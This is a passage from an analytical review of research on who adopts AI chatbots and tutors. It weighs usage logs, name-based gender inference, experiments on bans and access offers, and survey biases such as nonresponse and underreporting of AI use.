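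Schaaff and colleagues similarly explain women's four-point lead by noting that social science programmes, which often enrol more women, include Syntea in more of their courses. This is plausible, but they also describe rates of use as fairly close across subject groups. Suppose students in high-use programmes were 10 points more likely to use Syntea than other students. To account for the whole gap, women would have to be 41 points more likely than men to study in a high-use programme. The broad subject groups may hide larger differences between courses, so comparing men and women on the same course would be the best test.

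The monthly figure also counts both new and returning users. Of the 44,035 users, 2,509 were using Syntea for the first time and 41,526 had used it before. Schaaff and colleagues don't break this split down by gender or age, so women's lead could mean that more women start or that fewer stop. The 32,450 students who did not use Syntea that month include some who had never tried it and some who had given it up or moved on to courses without it. If none of them had ever tried it, about 7% of students new to Syntea started during February, and the rate was higher if many had.

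The log also records the hours and days when students were active. Men and women used Syntea at similar times of day, but the published charts scale each group's total to 100%, so they don't show which group used it more.

### A tutor in 200 classes

*Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has better data on how often students return. It covers an AI tutor inside a commercial learning platform during the spring 2025 semester. Of 11,406 students, 60.8% tried the tutor at least once. The median user had five sessions, a quarter of users had only one, and the most active quarter had 19 or more.

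The 60.8% is not typical of the platform, because Chen and colleagues chose the ten institutions, out of 573, where the most students used the tutor, and then the 20 classes with the highest use at each. A student could also have had all five sessions in one evening of revision, because a new session began after 15 minutes of inactivity or when the topic changed.

Students in STEM courses were 20 percentage points less likely to try the tutor, and those who did had 10.76 fewer sessions on average. The averages in the table are estimates from the published totals and differences.

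| Courses | Tried the tutor | Sessions per user | Sessions per enrolled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 51% | about 10 | about 5 |
| Other | 71% | about 21 | about 15 |

If STEM students had been as likely as others to try the tutor but still averaged 10 sessions, they would have had about 7 sessions per enrolled student. If the share who tried it had stayed at 51% but they had averaged 21 sessions, as other students did, they would have had about 11 per enrolled student. Most of the gap therefore arose after students first tried the tutor, as with the gender gap in weekly use at Middlebury.

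Students at the three highly selective universities were not clearly more likely to try the tutor or to have more sessions, but they used it differently. Of their sessions, 19.4% were "deep", meaning long exchanges with many questions about understanding, compared with 12.4% at other institutions. Sessions bunched around exams made up 10.7% of the total at the selective universities and 37.0% elsewhere. Selectivity therefore predicted only the kind of use, while field also predicted trying the tutor and returning to it. However, the study included only classes with high use, which leaves less variation in who tries the tutor and makes any effect of selectivity on trying it harder to detect.

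The measure of depth is also rough. The software looked for phrases such as "how to understand" and for signs of copied text, so a student who pasted in a problem to understand it might appear to be looking for a quick answer.

The number of students using the tutor peaked early in the semester and then fell, while the average number of sessions per active user rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that many students experimented with the tutor and a smaller group then used it increasingly often. But the average would also rise if light users left. If one student has one session a month and another has nine, the average is five, and it rises to nine when the first student stops.

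### Why logs of supplied tools can contradict surveys

At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes found that AI adoption was higher among men than women, and much higher among natural science students than literature students. Their survey asked about any AI, whereas each of these logs covers a single product, so students who prefer ChatGPT appear in the logs as non-users.

If men rely on outside products more than women do, that alone can reverse the gender gap in a university's log. Suppose that 90% of men and 80% of women at a university use some LLM. If 40% of the male users and 25% of the female users rely entirely on outside products, the university's log will contain 54% of the men and 60% of the women. Those figures are close to Syntea's, but Syntea's log doesn't record how many students used ChatGPT instead. At Middlebury, men were more likely than women to pay for a subscription, and someone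 who already pays for one chatbot has less reason to open another.

The reversal could also be partly real. Students get supplied tools free with their courses, so starting takes little initiative. In the 2025 British survey, women worried more than men about being accused of cheating, and the university's approval of a supplied tool should reduce that worry. If so, some women who avoid ChatGPT would use Syntea.

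Chen and colleagues point to differences in assignments to explain the gap between fields. STEM courses often set weekly problems with definite answers, which call for short visits, while other courses set more open-ended work. STEM students may also have preferred general chatbots or coding tools, but Chen and colleagues had no data on the use of these tools. Linking the log to a few survey questions about other tools would help separate students who avoid LLMs from those who use a different one.

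### Guessing gender from first names

Records from the chatbot companies cover many more people but contain less about them. ChatGPT's records did not include users' gender, so *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic researchers, inferred it from first names. The study compared the names of about 1.1 million users worldwide with public lists, including US Social Security records, a world dictionary of names and lists of Brazilian and Latin American names. It excluded names that were missing from the lists, were marked as ambiguous or had conflicting entries.

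In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of weekly users with classifiable names had typically masculine ones. That share fell to 63% by January 2024 and 48% by June 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the share of users with feminine names was still growing.

The method makes several kinds of error:

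- Some names belong to both sexes. In US records from 1880 to 2018, parents gave 10,773 of 98,400 names to both boys and girls, according to *What's in a Name?* (2021), though many of these are overwhelmingly used for one sex.
- The gender a name suggests can depend on the country, a problem that *The Legibility Gap* (2026) discusses. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany.
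- People don't always give their real names. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) describes an earlier attempt that could not classify about two-thirds of Twitter users.
- Name lists have only two categories, so they can't identify non-binary people, as *Gender Inference* (2023) points out.

The effect of wrong guesses can be calculated. If m is the true share of men, a the share of men whose names look feminine, and b the share of women whose names look masculine, then

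apparent share of men = m × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × b

If 5% of men's names and 5% of women's names are misclassified, a true male share of 80% appears as 77%, and a true share of 50% still appears as 50%. Equal errors therefore shrink a gap without reversing it, but unequal errors can reverse it. If 7% of men's names look feminine and only 1% of women's look masculine, a true male share of 51% appears as 48%. Wrong guesses could explain women's small lead in 2025, but hardly the fall in the male share from 80% to 48%. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) similarly accepts the method for broad trends but not as an accurate measure of use by gender.

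Leaving out unclassifiable names could cause a larger error. If these names are more common in countries where most users are men, dropping them overstates the share of women among all users.

Even perfect guesses would give women's share of users, not the share of women who use ChatGPT. Women's share of users can rise because men leave, even if no woman starts. If 60 men and 50 women use ChatGPT and 15 of the men move to Gemini, women's share rises from 45% to 53%. Such moves matter more now that ChatGPT has lost market share to its rivals. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) describes users increasingly choosing Gemini. But in Pew Research Center's 2026 US survey, equal shares of men and women used ChatGPT, which supports the finding that the gap has closed, at least in the United States. Men used chatbots more often, which a count of weekly users does not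 show.

### Early starters and younger users

ChatGPT's records are more reliable about when people started. Chatterji and colleagues grouped accounts by the quarter in which they signed up and found that earlier groups consistently sent more messages per active user than later ones. The Middlebury survey could not show whether early starters were also the heaviest users. This finding suggests that they often are. But the comparison covers only people active in a given week, so it leaves out early users who have given up ChatGPT. Total messages from the first group fell somewhat during 2023, which fits the decline among Dutch students in roughly the same period, and then rose to a new high.

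Among adults who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages. This figure depends on both how many people that age have accounts and how many messages each of them sends.

About 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. This figure leaves out much of the use in education because the sample excludes people who said they were under 18 and everyone on ChatGPT's education plans, including students using a plan their university bought.

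### Web visits linked to survey answers

*Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* (Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) combined survey answers with the browsing records of 1,367 adults, including people who didn't use ChatGPT. Participants had agreed to tracking software on their own computers and phones, which recorded visits to ChatGPT's website from December 2022 to October 2023. Only 161 people (11.8%) visited the site in that period. Half of them visited at most four times, and half were active in at most three separate weeks.

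The researchers analysed three outcomes separately: whether people ever visited, how many visits they made, and in how many weeks they visited. The last two analyses cover only the 161 visitors. The table gives odds ratios for ever visiting and ratios of counts for visits and weeks.

| Characteristic | Odds of ever visiting | Number of visits | Weeks with a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
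| Being a man | 1.37 (not significant) | 1.39 (not significant) | 1.12 (not significant) |
| More education* | 1.23 | 0.89 (not significant) | 0.98 (not significant) |
| Higher income* | 1.09 (not significant) | 0.95 (not significant) | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Greater need for cognition* | Not selected | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| Writing in more areas of life* | Not selected | 1.47 | 1.22 |

*Per standard deviation.

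Older people were less likely to start and also came back less. Better-educated people were more likely to start, but showed no clear difference afterwards. Need for cognition is the enjoyment of hard thinking, and Franke and colleagues derive affinity for technology from it. It predicted only how much visitors used ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that it has no effect on starting, because the researchers first ran a procedure that discards weaker predictors, and a discarded trait may still have a small effect. With only 161 users, the results for visits and weeks are also uncertain.

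Kacperski and colleagues did not find that gender affected use. They standardized all characteristics, so their odds ratio of 1.17 is for one standard deviation of gender, which is about half the difference between a man and a woman. Assuming men had the higher code, the odds ratio between men and women is about 1.37, with an interval from roughly 0.90 to 2.07. This interval includes both 1 (no gap) and the 1.41 found in the worldwide synthesis, so the result doesn't rule out the usual gender gap.

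Few rivals to ChatGPT were available in Germany in 2023, so the study missed much less by tracking a single website than it would today. However, the tracking software was on personal devices, and some of the full-time employees, who were less likely to visit ChatGPT on them, may have used it on a computer at work.

### Schooling around the world

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examines what people did with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. An LLM sorted conversations from a sample of 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. Schooling was the most common use in 66.7% of countries. It was especially common in poorer countries, while leisure was more common in richer ones. Of the users who turned to Copilot for schooling at all, 57.8% used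 it mostly for that.

Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations for the pattern by income. Students may start before other people, and poorer countries may be at an earlier stage of adoption. People in richer countries may pay for a different chatbot for work and use Copilot for other things. Or people's needs may differ between richer and poorer countries. If the first explanation is right, schooling's share of Copilot use would fall as other groups start, even if students used it as much as before.

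Daepp and Slaughter left anyone with fewer than five conversations out of their sample because they wanted people who found the tool useful. Their term "early adopters" therefore refers to people who came back rather than those who started before others. A similar rule could have removed up to half the users of the tutor that Chen and colleagues studied.

The study counts homework-style questions as schooling but learning for pleasure as leisure, so its figures for schooling miss many self-directed learners. The categories are also hard to tell apart, and two human reviewers chose the same one for only about 70% of conversations.

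### People and tools outside the logs

| Log | Are non-users visible? | Gender and age |
|---|---|---|
| Syntea | Yes, from enrolment records | Both, from university records |
| Tutor in 200 classes | Yes, from class lists | Neither |
| ChatGPT | No | Gender guessed from names; age given by some users |
| German web tracking | Yes, within the panel | Both, from a survey |
| Bing Copilot | No | Neither |

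Researchers can't calculate an adoption rate from a log that leaves out non-users. They also can't tell from the log whether someone who never appears in it refuses to use LLMs, has never heard of them or uses another product.

Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of accounts to exceed the number of people, because one person may have two accounts or use ChatGPT on two devices without logging in. Someone who tries it once on each account or device can look like two people who never returned. Shared accounts cause the opposite error. If a brother and sister use one account, the log shows one heavy user with the name and age of whoever signed up.

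Asking users for their own records avoids some of these problems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age and gender. This meant they didn't have to guess gender from names, or rely on memory for when someone started, unless that person had deleted their first conversation. But everyone in the sample already used ChatGPT, did paid tasks online and was willing to share their conversations. Because the sample was selected this way, the fact that two-thirds were men is weak evidence of who uses ChatGPT in those countries.

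Logs also don't measure attitudes directly. Even the German survey, which came from a project on political opinions, had no questions about AI. A university could fill this gap by surveying new students before giving them access to its own tool and linking their answers to the log with their consent.

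## Experiments: changing the rules, offering access and offering the tool

Surveys and logs record what people chose to do under the rules and with the help they already had. Researchers can randomly assign a ban, an offer of help or a training course, though not age or gender. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike, so a clear difference in their later behaviour comes from what they were assigned.

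To see whether men and women respond differently, researchers estimate the effect for each and subtract one from the other. The reason for a difference can be unclear, because the men and women in a sample may also differ in grades, confidence or plans. Detecting a difference also takes a large sample, because when half the sample are men and half are women, the margin of error on the difference is twice as wide as on the overall effect.

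### A ban on ChatGPT in an imaginary course

*Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) surveyed 595 students at NHH, a Norwegian business school, between November 2023 and April 2024. It found that 75.7% of men and 60.7% of women used ChatGPT or similar tools occasionally or all the time, while the rest had never used them or had used them only a few times. Men were also more than twice as likely to pay for a subscription (23.3% compared with 10.7%). All the students were on much the same programme, with few optional subjects, so field of study can't explain the gap.

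Most of the gap came from the first-year course, where only 33.8% of women were high users, compared with at least 85% of women in later years. Women therefore seem to be starting later rather than refusing permanently, although the gap in paid subscriptions remained among older students.

The gender gap also depended on grades. About 88% of women in the bottom two fifths for university admission grades were high users, similar to the share of men. In each of the top three fifths, the figure for women was below 55%, while men's use hardly varied with grades. Carvajal and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and only 328 students gave a grade, 145 of them women. Each fifth therefore contains about 29 women, so its figure has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. The downward trend among women is more reliable than the figure for any one fifth.

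Attitudes statistically accounted for almost all of the gap in high use, which shrank from 15 points to 0.8 after adjustment for background, views on cheating, enjoyment, persistence and similar measures. But the researchers acknowledge that these attitudes may result from use.

Their experiment avoids this problem by changing a rule. Students read about an eight-week environmental policy course in which the professor explicitly allowed or explicitly forbade ChatGPT, with the version chosen at random. They then rated how likely they would be to use it throughout the course. The table counts those who answered "likely" or "very likely".

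| Rule in the imagined course | Women intending to use ChatGPT | Men intending to use ChatGPT | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 82.8% | 87.3% | 4.5 | 1.43 |
| Forbidden | 45.6% | 66.7% | 21.1 | 2.39 |

The ban cut intended use by 37.2 points among women and 20.7 among men. If half the women and half the men read each version, the 16.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. Women therefore probably responded more strongly, but perhaps only slightly.

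The result is weaker when measured in odds. The ban reduced women's odds of intending to use ChatGPT to 0.17 times their level under permission, and men's to 0.29 times. The ratio of the two is 0.60, with an interval from roughly 0.27 to 1.3, which includes 1, or no difference between women and men. If women's odds had fallen only in the same proportion as men's, their intended use would still have dropped to 58%, opening a gap of 8 percentage points. Percentage points are still the more useful measure for a university deciding whether to ban ChatGPT.

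Carvajal and colleagues conclude that explicit permission closes the gender gap. The 4.5-point gap under permission was not significant, but its margin of error is about 8 points, so a real gap of 12 points is possible. The experiment also had no version in which the professor said nothing about ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether permission narrows the usual gap or a ban widens it. This matters because Baek and colleagues found that many students don't know their college's rules. Contractor and Reyes did ask Middlebury students about a course with no explicit policy, but they did not assign the policies at random.

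NHH itself published clear guidelines on AI in December 2023. Men were more likely than women to use AI "all the time" among students surveyed before then, but not among those surveyed afterwards. This fits the experiment, but the later group was smaller and came from different courses than the earlier one.

### Intending to obey a ban

The Norwegian experiment measured what students said they would do in a hypothetical course, with no deadline or penalty. In a real course, the risk of a penalty might lead some of the men who said they would ignore a ban to obey it, and a deadline might lead some of the women who said they would obey it to use ChatGPT.

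Students may also have given the answer that made them look good. Carvajal and colleagues think this unlikely, because the ban deterred women with top grades most, and a wish to look good would have to vary with both gender and grades to produce that pattern. But they also suggest that top female students may care more about how professors see them. If so, they could be especially likely to give an answer a professor would approve of, even in an anonymous survey. The pattern by grade is also uncertain because the 145 women were divided into five grade groups and two versions, with only about 15 women in each combination.

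Adjusting for attitudes to ChatGPT did not reduce the difference between men's and women's responses to the ban. The researchers suggest that women are more inclined to follow rules, which is a different explanation from worry about AI's risks.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports an experiment at Middlebury in which about 1% of the students forbidden to use AI while learning used it anyway. But a ban is much easier to obey during one scheduled session than during eight weeks of coursework. Of the students allowed to use AI, about 66% used the ChatGPT account provided.

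### What managers think of AI skills

Carvajal and colleagues also tested whether avoiding AI could harm women's careers. In June 2024 they asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to score fictional job candidates whose gender, grades and skills varied at random. Women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if their profile listed expertise in generative AI instead of Microsoft Office, while men with top grades gained nothing. The advantage for women appeared among managers who believed that male students used AI more, perhaps because they found the skill more informative about a woman than about a man.

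Grades still mattered more than AI expertise. Men with average grades and AI expertise scored 11.1% lower than women with top grades and no AI expertise, so the top women who avoid AI would still look like strong candidates. A line on a CV is also weak evidence of how much someone has used ChatGPT.

In a second test, managers chose which of two workers to put on a promotion track. Both had produced work of equal quality, one in six days and the other in eight. Managers chose the faster worker 74% of the time when they did not know who had used AI, but 56% of the time when they knew that the faster worker had. Using AI may therefore help workers' careers more when their managers do not know about it.

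### Offers of help in Kenya

Women may use LLMs less because fewer of them have had a convenient chance to start. Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested this in Kenya in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, which also includes an earlier version of the worldwide synthesis. Jackson (2025) reports in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* that the researchers asked more than 17,000 adults whether they wanted help downloading or accessing ChatGPT, and that women were 13.1% less likely than men to take up the offer.

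*Are women missing out on AI*, an essay about an earlier draft, puts the gap at 12% and adds that the participants were Facebook users. It also describes a smaller study of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who were given an AI business adviser on WhatsApp, in which women were 14% less likely than men to ask for advice. If half the sample were women and about half of the men used the adviser, this gap could be due to chance.

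In Kenya, women accepted the same offer less often than men, which suggests that the lack of easy access wasn't the only obstacle, at least for people already on Facebook. The result doesn't show whether women had less time, paid more for mobile data, trusted the offer less or expected less from ChatGPT. Otis and colleagues describe access as "equalized" in the Harvard version of the paper and "improved" in the preprint. "Improved" is more accurate, because help with downloading an app doesn't remove differences in the phones people own.

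Women's shortfall in Kenya was about half the 24.6% found across the surveys in the earlier draft. This comparison is loose because the surveys covered different people and asked about use rather than the response to an offer. Otis and colleagues think equal access might shrink the gap but is unlikely to close it, according to the workplace publication Charter. A better test would make the offer to a random half of the participants and compare later use in both halves.

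The gap in take-up may also understate the original difference in interest between men and women. If more men than women already used ChatGPT, many of the keenest men did not need the offer.

### Free GPT-4 in a programming course

In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues studied students who had chosen to take a free online programming course. They randomly gave 3,581 of the 5,831 active students a chat tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4, announced it by email and put a button for it on the course page. Only 14.2% of them used it before an optional exam about nine days later.

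About 12.9% of women and 15.9% of other students used the tool, based on the published shares of women among users and non-users. Women were 19% less likely to use it, a gap of 3 percentage points with a margin of error of just over 2. Users and non-users had almost the same programming experience, so prior skill doesn't seem to have mattered. Users were about a year older on average. In the least developed countries, 14.4% of students with access used the tool, almost exactly the overall rate, but this group had only 111 students.

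These students didn't have to find a chatbot or pay for one, but most still didn't use the one they were offered. The introduction to the tool warned that it could make mistakes and harm learning, which may have discouraged some students. Others may have preferred ordinary ChatGPT, although only about 2% said in a survey after the course that they had used it outside class.

Offering access reduced exam participation. Of the students with access, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of those without. Universities that offer a chatbot to narrow a gap in use should therefore check whether the offer has other effects.

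### Who abandons a task that needs a chatbot

In *Opting Out of Generative AI*, Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski (2025) recorded what people did when a task required a chatbot. In September 2023 they asked 1,636 German residents aged 25 to 64 to consider the arguments for and against a renewable energy law. One group only had to think and write down an opinion. A second had to search the web and supply links. The third had to discuss the law with Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, and paste in a link to the conversation. The researchers counted people as avoiding the task if they abandoned the survey or submitted something unrelated.

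| People who avoided the task | Opinion only | Web search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16.8% | 30.9% | 51.0% |
| Had used a chatbot before | 17% | 19% | 35% |
| Had never used one | 17% | 40% | 63% |

Avoidance was 20 percentage points higher for the chatbot task than for the web search. Ulloa and colleagues attribute the difference to reluctance to use a chatbot, because they consider the chatbot task easier. Participants only had to open a link, type a request and copy another link. But the survey would not continue without a valid conversation link, so someone who used Perplexity and then couldn't find the link would count as avoiding the task. Only 37 participants had used Perplexity before. The published version defines avoidance as "deliberate refusal or discontinuation", but the measure can't distinguish people who refused from people who got stuck.

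The researchers also recruited extra people for the chatbot group because so many were dropping out. They suspect that people who joined the study later were less motivated, which may have raised the 51% somewhat.

Less educated participants were much more likely to avoid the chatbot, and this link remained after adjustment for attitudes and experience. About 74% of the least educated avoided it. But less educated participants also avoided the web search more. With the opinion task as the baseline, the odds ratios for the link between education and avoidance were 0.34 for the chatbot and 0.36 for the web search. Education therefore predicted who would do an online task, with little sign of a special effect for chatbots.

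The same is true of experience. People who had used a chatbot before were about half as likely as others to avoid the web search, even though it didn't require a chatbot. Their experience probably reflects a general ease with online tools, as with the older language tools in the Italian survey. Age also predicted avoidance of both tasks. Gender was significantly linked only to avoiding the chatbot, which women were more likely to do than men. This doesn't prove that the gender gap was wider for the chatbot than for the search.

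### Trials of encouragement and training

Few trials have randomly assigned AI training or free subscriptions to students or teachers and then compared later use by gender, age or prior skill. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two trials that come close, both in a compulsory econometrics course at a Chilean university. All students could use a free ChatGPT-based assistant built from the course materials. Before the midterm exam, a random third received three messages encouraging them to try it.

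Among the 303 students in the analysis, the messages raised the share who had used the assistant by 11 percentage points, from 51%, though the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 23 points. They also raised the average number of uses per student by 1.2, from 1.8. If the messages had worked only by bringing in new users, those users would have had to average about 11 uses each, compared with 3.5 among users who got no messages. More likely, the messages also prompted existing users to return, although both estimates are imprecise.

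Before the final exam, Gallegos sent a newly drawn half of the students advice on using the assistant as a tutor, with prompts they could copy. Use again rose by 11 points, and the share who used it mainly as a tutor rose by 10 points, from 62%. Exam results also improved, which they had not done after the first set of messages. The advice did not raise the share of students who used any AI tool for studying, which was already 95% among those who did not receive it. The trials therefore changed whether and how students used one assistant, but not whether they used LLMs at all.

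Gallegos balanced the groups by gender but reports effects only for all students together. A breakdown by gender would show little, because only about 28 women received the first messages. The margin of error for the difference between men's and women's responses would be around 26 points, more than twice the overall effect.

The AEA RCT Registry's *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption* (2025) describes a trial designed to test whether university students in Australia underestimate how much their peers use and value AI, and whether correcting them changes their own use. The researchers plan to measure, among other things, whether students use AI at all, how often each week and for how long each day, and to compare groups, including men and women. At NHH, such a correction might do little to close the gender gap, because men and women there made similar guesses, both thinking that almost 75% of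 their fellow students used ChatGPT.

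## What answers given once, by volunteers, cannot show

Trials that assign training or access are rare, so most of the evidence on age, gender, attitudes and AI literacy comes from people who chose to fill in a questionnaire, usually once. Some errors in their answers make adoption look higher than it is, others make it look lower, and some change the measured gap between two groups.

### Who answers

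People who take paid surveys use chatbots more than the public does. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific in July 2026 without selecting them for their use of AI. Of the 500 they later questioned again, 63.4% used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32.2% daily. In Pew's 2026 survey of US adults, 44% used ChatGPT at all. The comparison is rough because 71% of the Prolific sample lived in the UK, but a difference this large suggests that surveys on Prolific overstate adoption and reach too few non-users.

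Some workers may have a chatbot answer the survey for them, though this seems to be a small problem. Sehgal and colleagues examined 712,930 submissions by 408 weekly ChatGPT users and found help from ChatGPT in 1% of the submissions.

An invitation that names AI as the subject, like the one Terzimehić and colleagues used in Germany, probably attracts even more users. Its effect on the measured gender gap depends on whether it attracts male and female users equally. Suppose that 60% of men and 50% of women at a college use LLMs.

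| How much likelier users are to answer than non-users | Men who report use | Women who report use | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 60% | 50% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Twice as likely, for both sexes | 75% | 67% | 8 | 1.5 |
| Four times for men, twice for women | 86% | 67% | 19 | 3.0 |
| Twice for men, four times for women | 75% | 80% | −5 | 0.75 |

In the second row, both rates are too high but the odds ratio is correct, because the odds of use have doubled for each sex. The last row shows how a survey can find that women use AI more when they really use it less. This may have happened in the survey by Downey and colleagues, which had a very low response rate.

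A low response rate makes errors of this kind possible but doesn't prove that they occurred. At Middlebury, 26.8% of students began the survey by Contractor and Reyes, and 23% reached the questions about AI. Of those who reached them, 82.7% used AI. The share for the whole college would be about 19% if none of the other students used AI, and 96% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't rule them out. A student-run survey the following spring, which 37% of students answered, gave a similar figure of 85.2%. The similarity is reassuring, unless students who don't use AI tended to skip both surveys.

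### A percentage from 15 people

Surveys that attract mostly users have few non-users to describe, and the German survey had 15. The table shows how far the true share could be from the sample share, even if the sample were random.

| People with some characteristic | Share in the sample | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| 10 of 15 | 67% | 38–88% |
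| 60 of 150 | 40% | 32–48% |
| 600 of 1,500 | 40% | 37.5–42.5% |

Ten of the 15 people who had never used an LLM were women, compared with 46% of those who learned with LLMs. The confidence interval for the non-users, 38% to 88%, includes 46%, so the survey can't show that women were more likely to be non-users. The true difference would have to be about 37 percentage points for a comparison of 15 non-users with 678 learners to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

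Non-users made up 1.9% of the sample, so finding 150 of them in the same way would have taken about 7,800 participants. They would still have been unusual non-users, because all would have joined an online panel and agreed to answer questions about LLMs. The intervals in the table don't account for this selection.

### What weighting can repair

Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it. Each person's answer counts in proportion to

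weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the respondents

At Middlebury, seniors were 28.7% of students but 21.3% of respondents, so weighting by year of study would count each senior who responded as 1.35 people. First-years were overrepresented, so each would count as 0.82. Contractor and Reyes weighted by major instead. This left some differences in year and race, but their main results were similar when they tried other weights.

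Weighting assumes that within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. In addition to their national sample, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, about a quarter of the student body. Women made up 56% of the respondents and 50% of the student body. Suppose that 80% of the men and 70% of the women who answered used AI. The estimated share of users would be 74.4% unweighted and 75% weighted by gender. But if users of both sexes were twice as likely to answer as non-users, the true share would be about 60%, and weighting by gender would have moved the estimate 0.6 points further from it.

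Large weights also make results less precise. If 10 people in a sample of 100 represent half the population, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average from 36 people.

### What people admit

Some students who use AI may deny it, even in an anonymous survey. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 University of Chicago students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while the figure for peers was about 90%. Imas adds in *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (Chicago Booth Review, 2025) that the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

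Asking students about their peers is a form of indirect questioning, since they may be ashamed of their own use but have no reason to hide other people's. An article from the University of Chicago argues that reports of own use and peers' use should agree on average, because both describe the same population. To find out why they didn't, Ling and colleagues described the gap to other undergraduates, who mostly attributed it to shame and fear of seeming incapable. Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to the 90% reported for peers than to the 60% students reported for themselves, but says that only records of what students do on their computers could confirm this.

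The Hechinger Report describes another possible explanation, which the researchers also considered, that students may overestimate how many of their peers use AI because they notice ChatGPT on other people's screens and hear people talk about it. Public health researchers often find that students overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs or have casual sex. The second survey, of 98 undergraduates, can't show whether this explanation is right, because those students were also guessing about other people.

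The wording of the question could produce a gap too. According to the Hechinger Report, 90% of students believed that the average student on campus used AI. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student does use it. Even if everyone answered accurately, 60% would say they use AI themselves and 100% could say the average student does. The answers about days per week don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of a real discrepancy. Asking students to guess the percentage of their peers who use AI would also avoid it. At the Norwegian business school NHH, students' guesses were fairly close to their own reported use.

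The gap was even wider for misuse in Dartmouth's national survey. Only 11% of students said they used AI to find answers to problem sets, but 49% thought their peers did. For pasting in AI text with little editing, the figures were 8% and 50%. The 49% and 50% are shares of students who think their peers do these things, not estimates of how many peers do them. Students answered the questions about peers first, which could have made it easier to admit their own misuse or encouraged them to present themselves as better than their peers.

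Dartmouth suggests that colleges publish what students report about their own use, to relieve the pressure to keep up with others. This makes sense if students overestimate how much their peers use language models. But if Ling and colleagues are right that students underreport their own use, the published figures would be too low and would lead students to underestimate their peers' use.

### List experiments

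In a list experiment, another indirect method, people report on their own behaviour but their individual answers stay hidden. One random group sees several harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. A second random group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

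Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. Students given four harmless statements counted 1.821 as true on average, while those whose list also included a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT counted 2.058. The difference of 0.237 implies that 23.7% had cheated, but only 9.6% admitted it when asked directly. The 95% interval for the 14-point gap between the methods runs from nearly 0 to 28 points, so students probably hid some cheating, but it is unclear how much.

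Estimates for smaller groups are too imprecise to be useful. Nguyen and Goto put past cheating at about 33% among women in later years of study, 43 points higher than among newly enrolled women. That implies an impossible rate of minus 10% for the new students. With about 900 students, the margin of error on the difference between men and women is about 27 points, so the method could hardly show whether one sex hides more cheating.

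In the survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 11.3% of Prolific workers said, when asked directly, that they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. How much people hide therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and the setting. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of social desirability bias, warns that indirect methods may also confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

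Making a survey anonymous can remove the information researchers need to compare groups. *Early Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Computing Education* (2024) collected no identifying information because the researchers worried that students would hide use that looked like cheating. It recorded only two personal details, level of degree and years enrolled. That may have made the answers more honest, but it ruled out any comparison by age or gender.

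### When hidden use changes a gap

Underreporting always makes adoption look too low, but its effect on the gap between two groups depends on who hides more. If a share h of a group's users hide their use, then

reported rate = true rate × (1 − h)

| True rates, men and women | Users who hide it, men and women | Reported rates | True gap in points | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 20% and 20% | 64% and 56% | 10 | 8 |
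| 80% and 70% | 10% and 25% | 72% and 52.5% | 10 | 19.5 |
| 80% and 80% | 10% and 25% | 72% and 60% | 0 | 12 |
| 80% and 70% | 25% and 10% | 60% and 63% | 10 | −3 |

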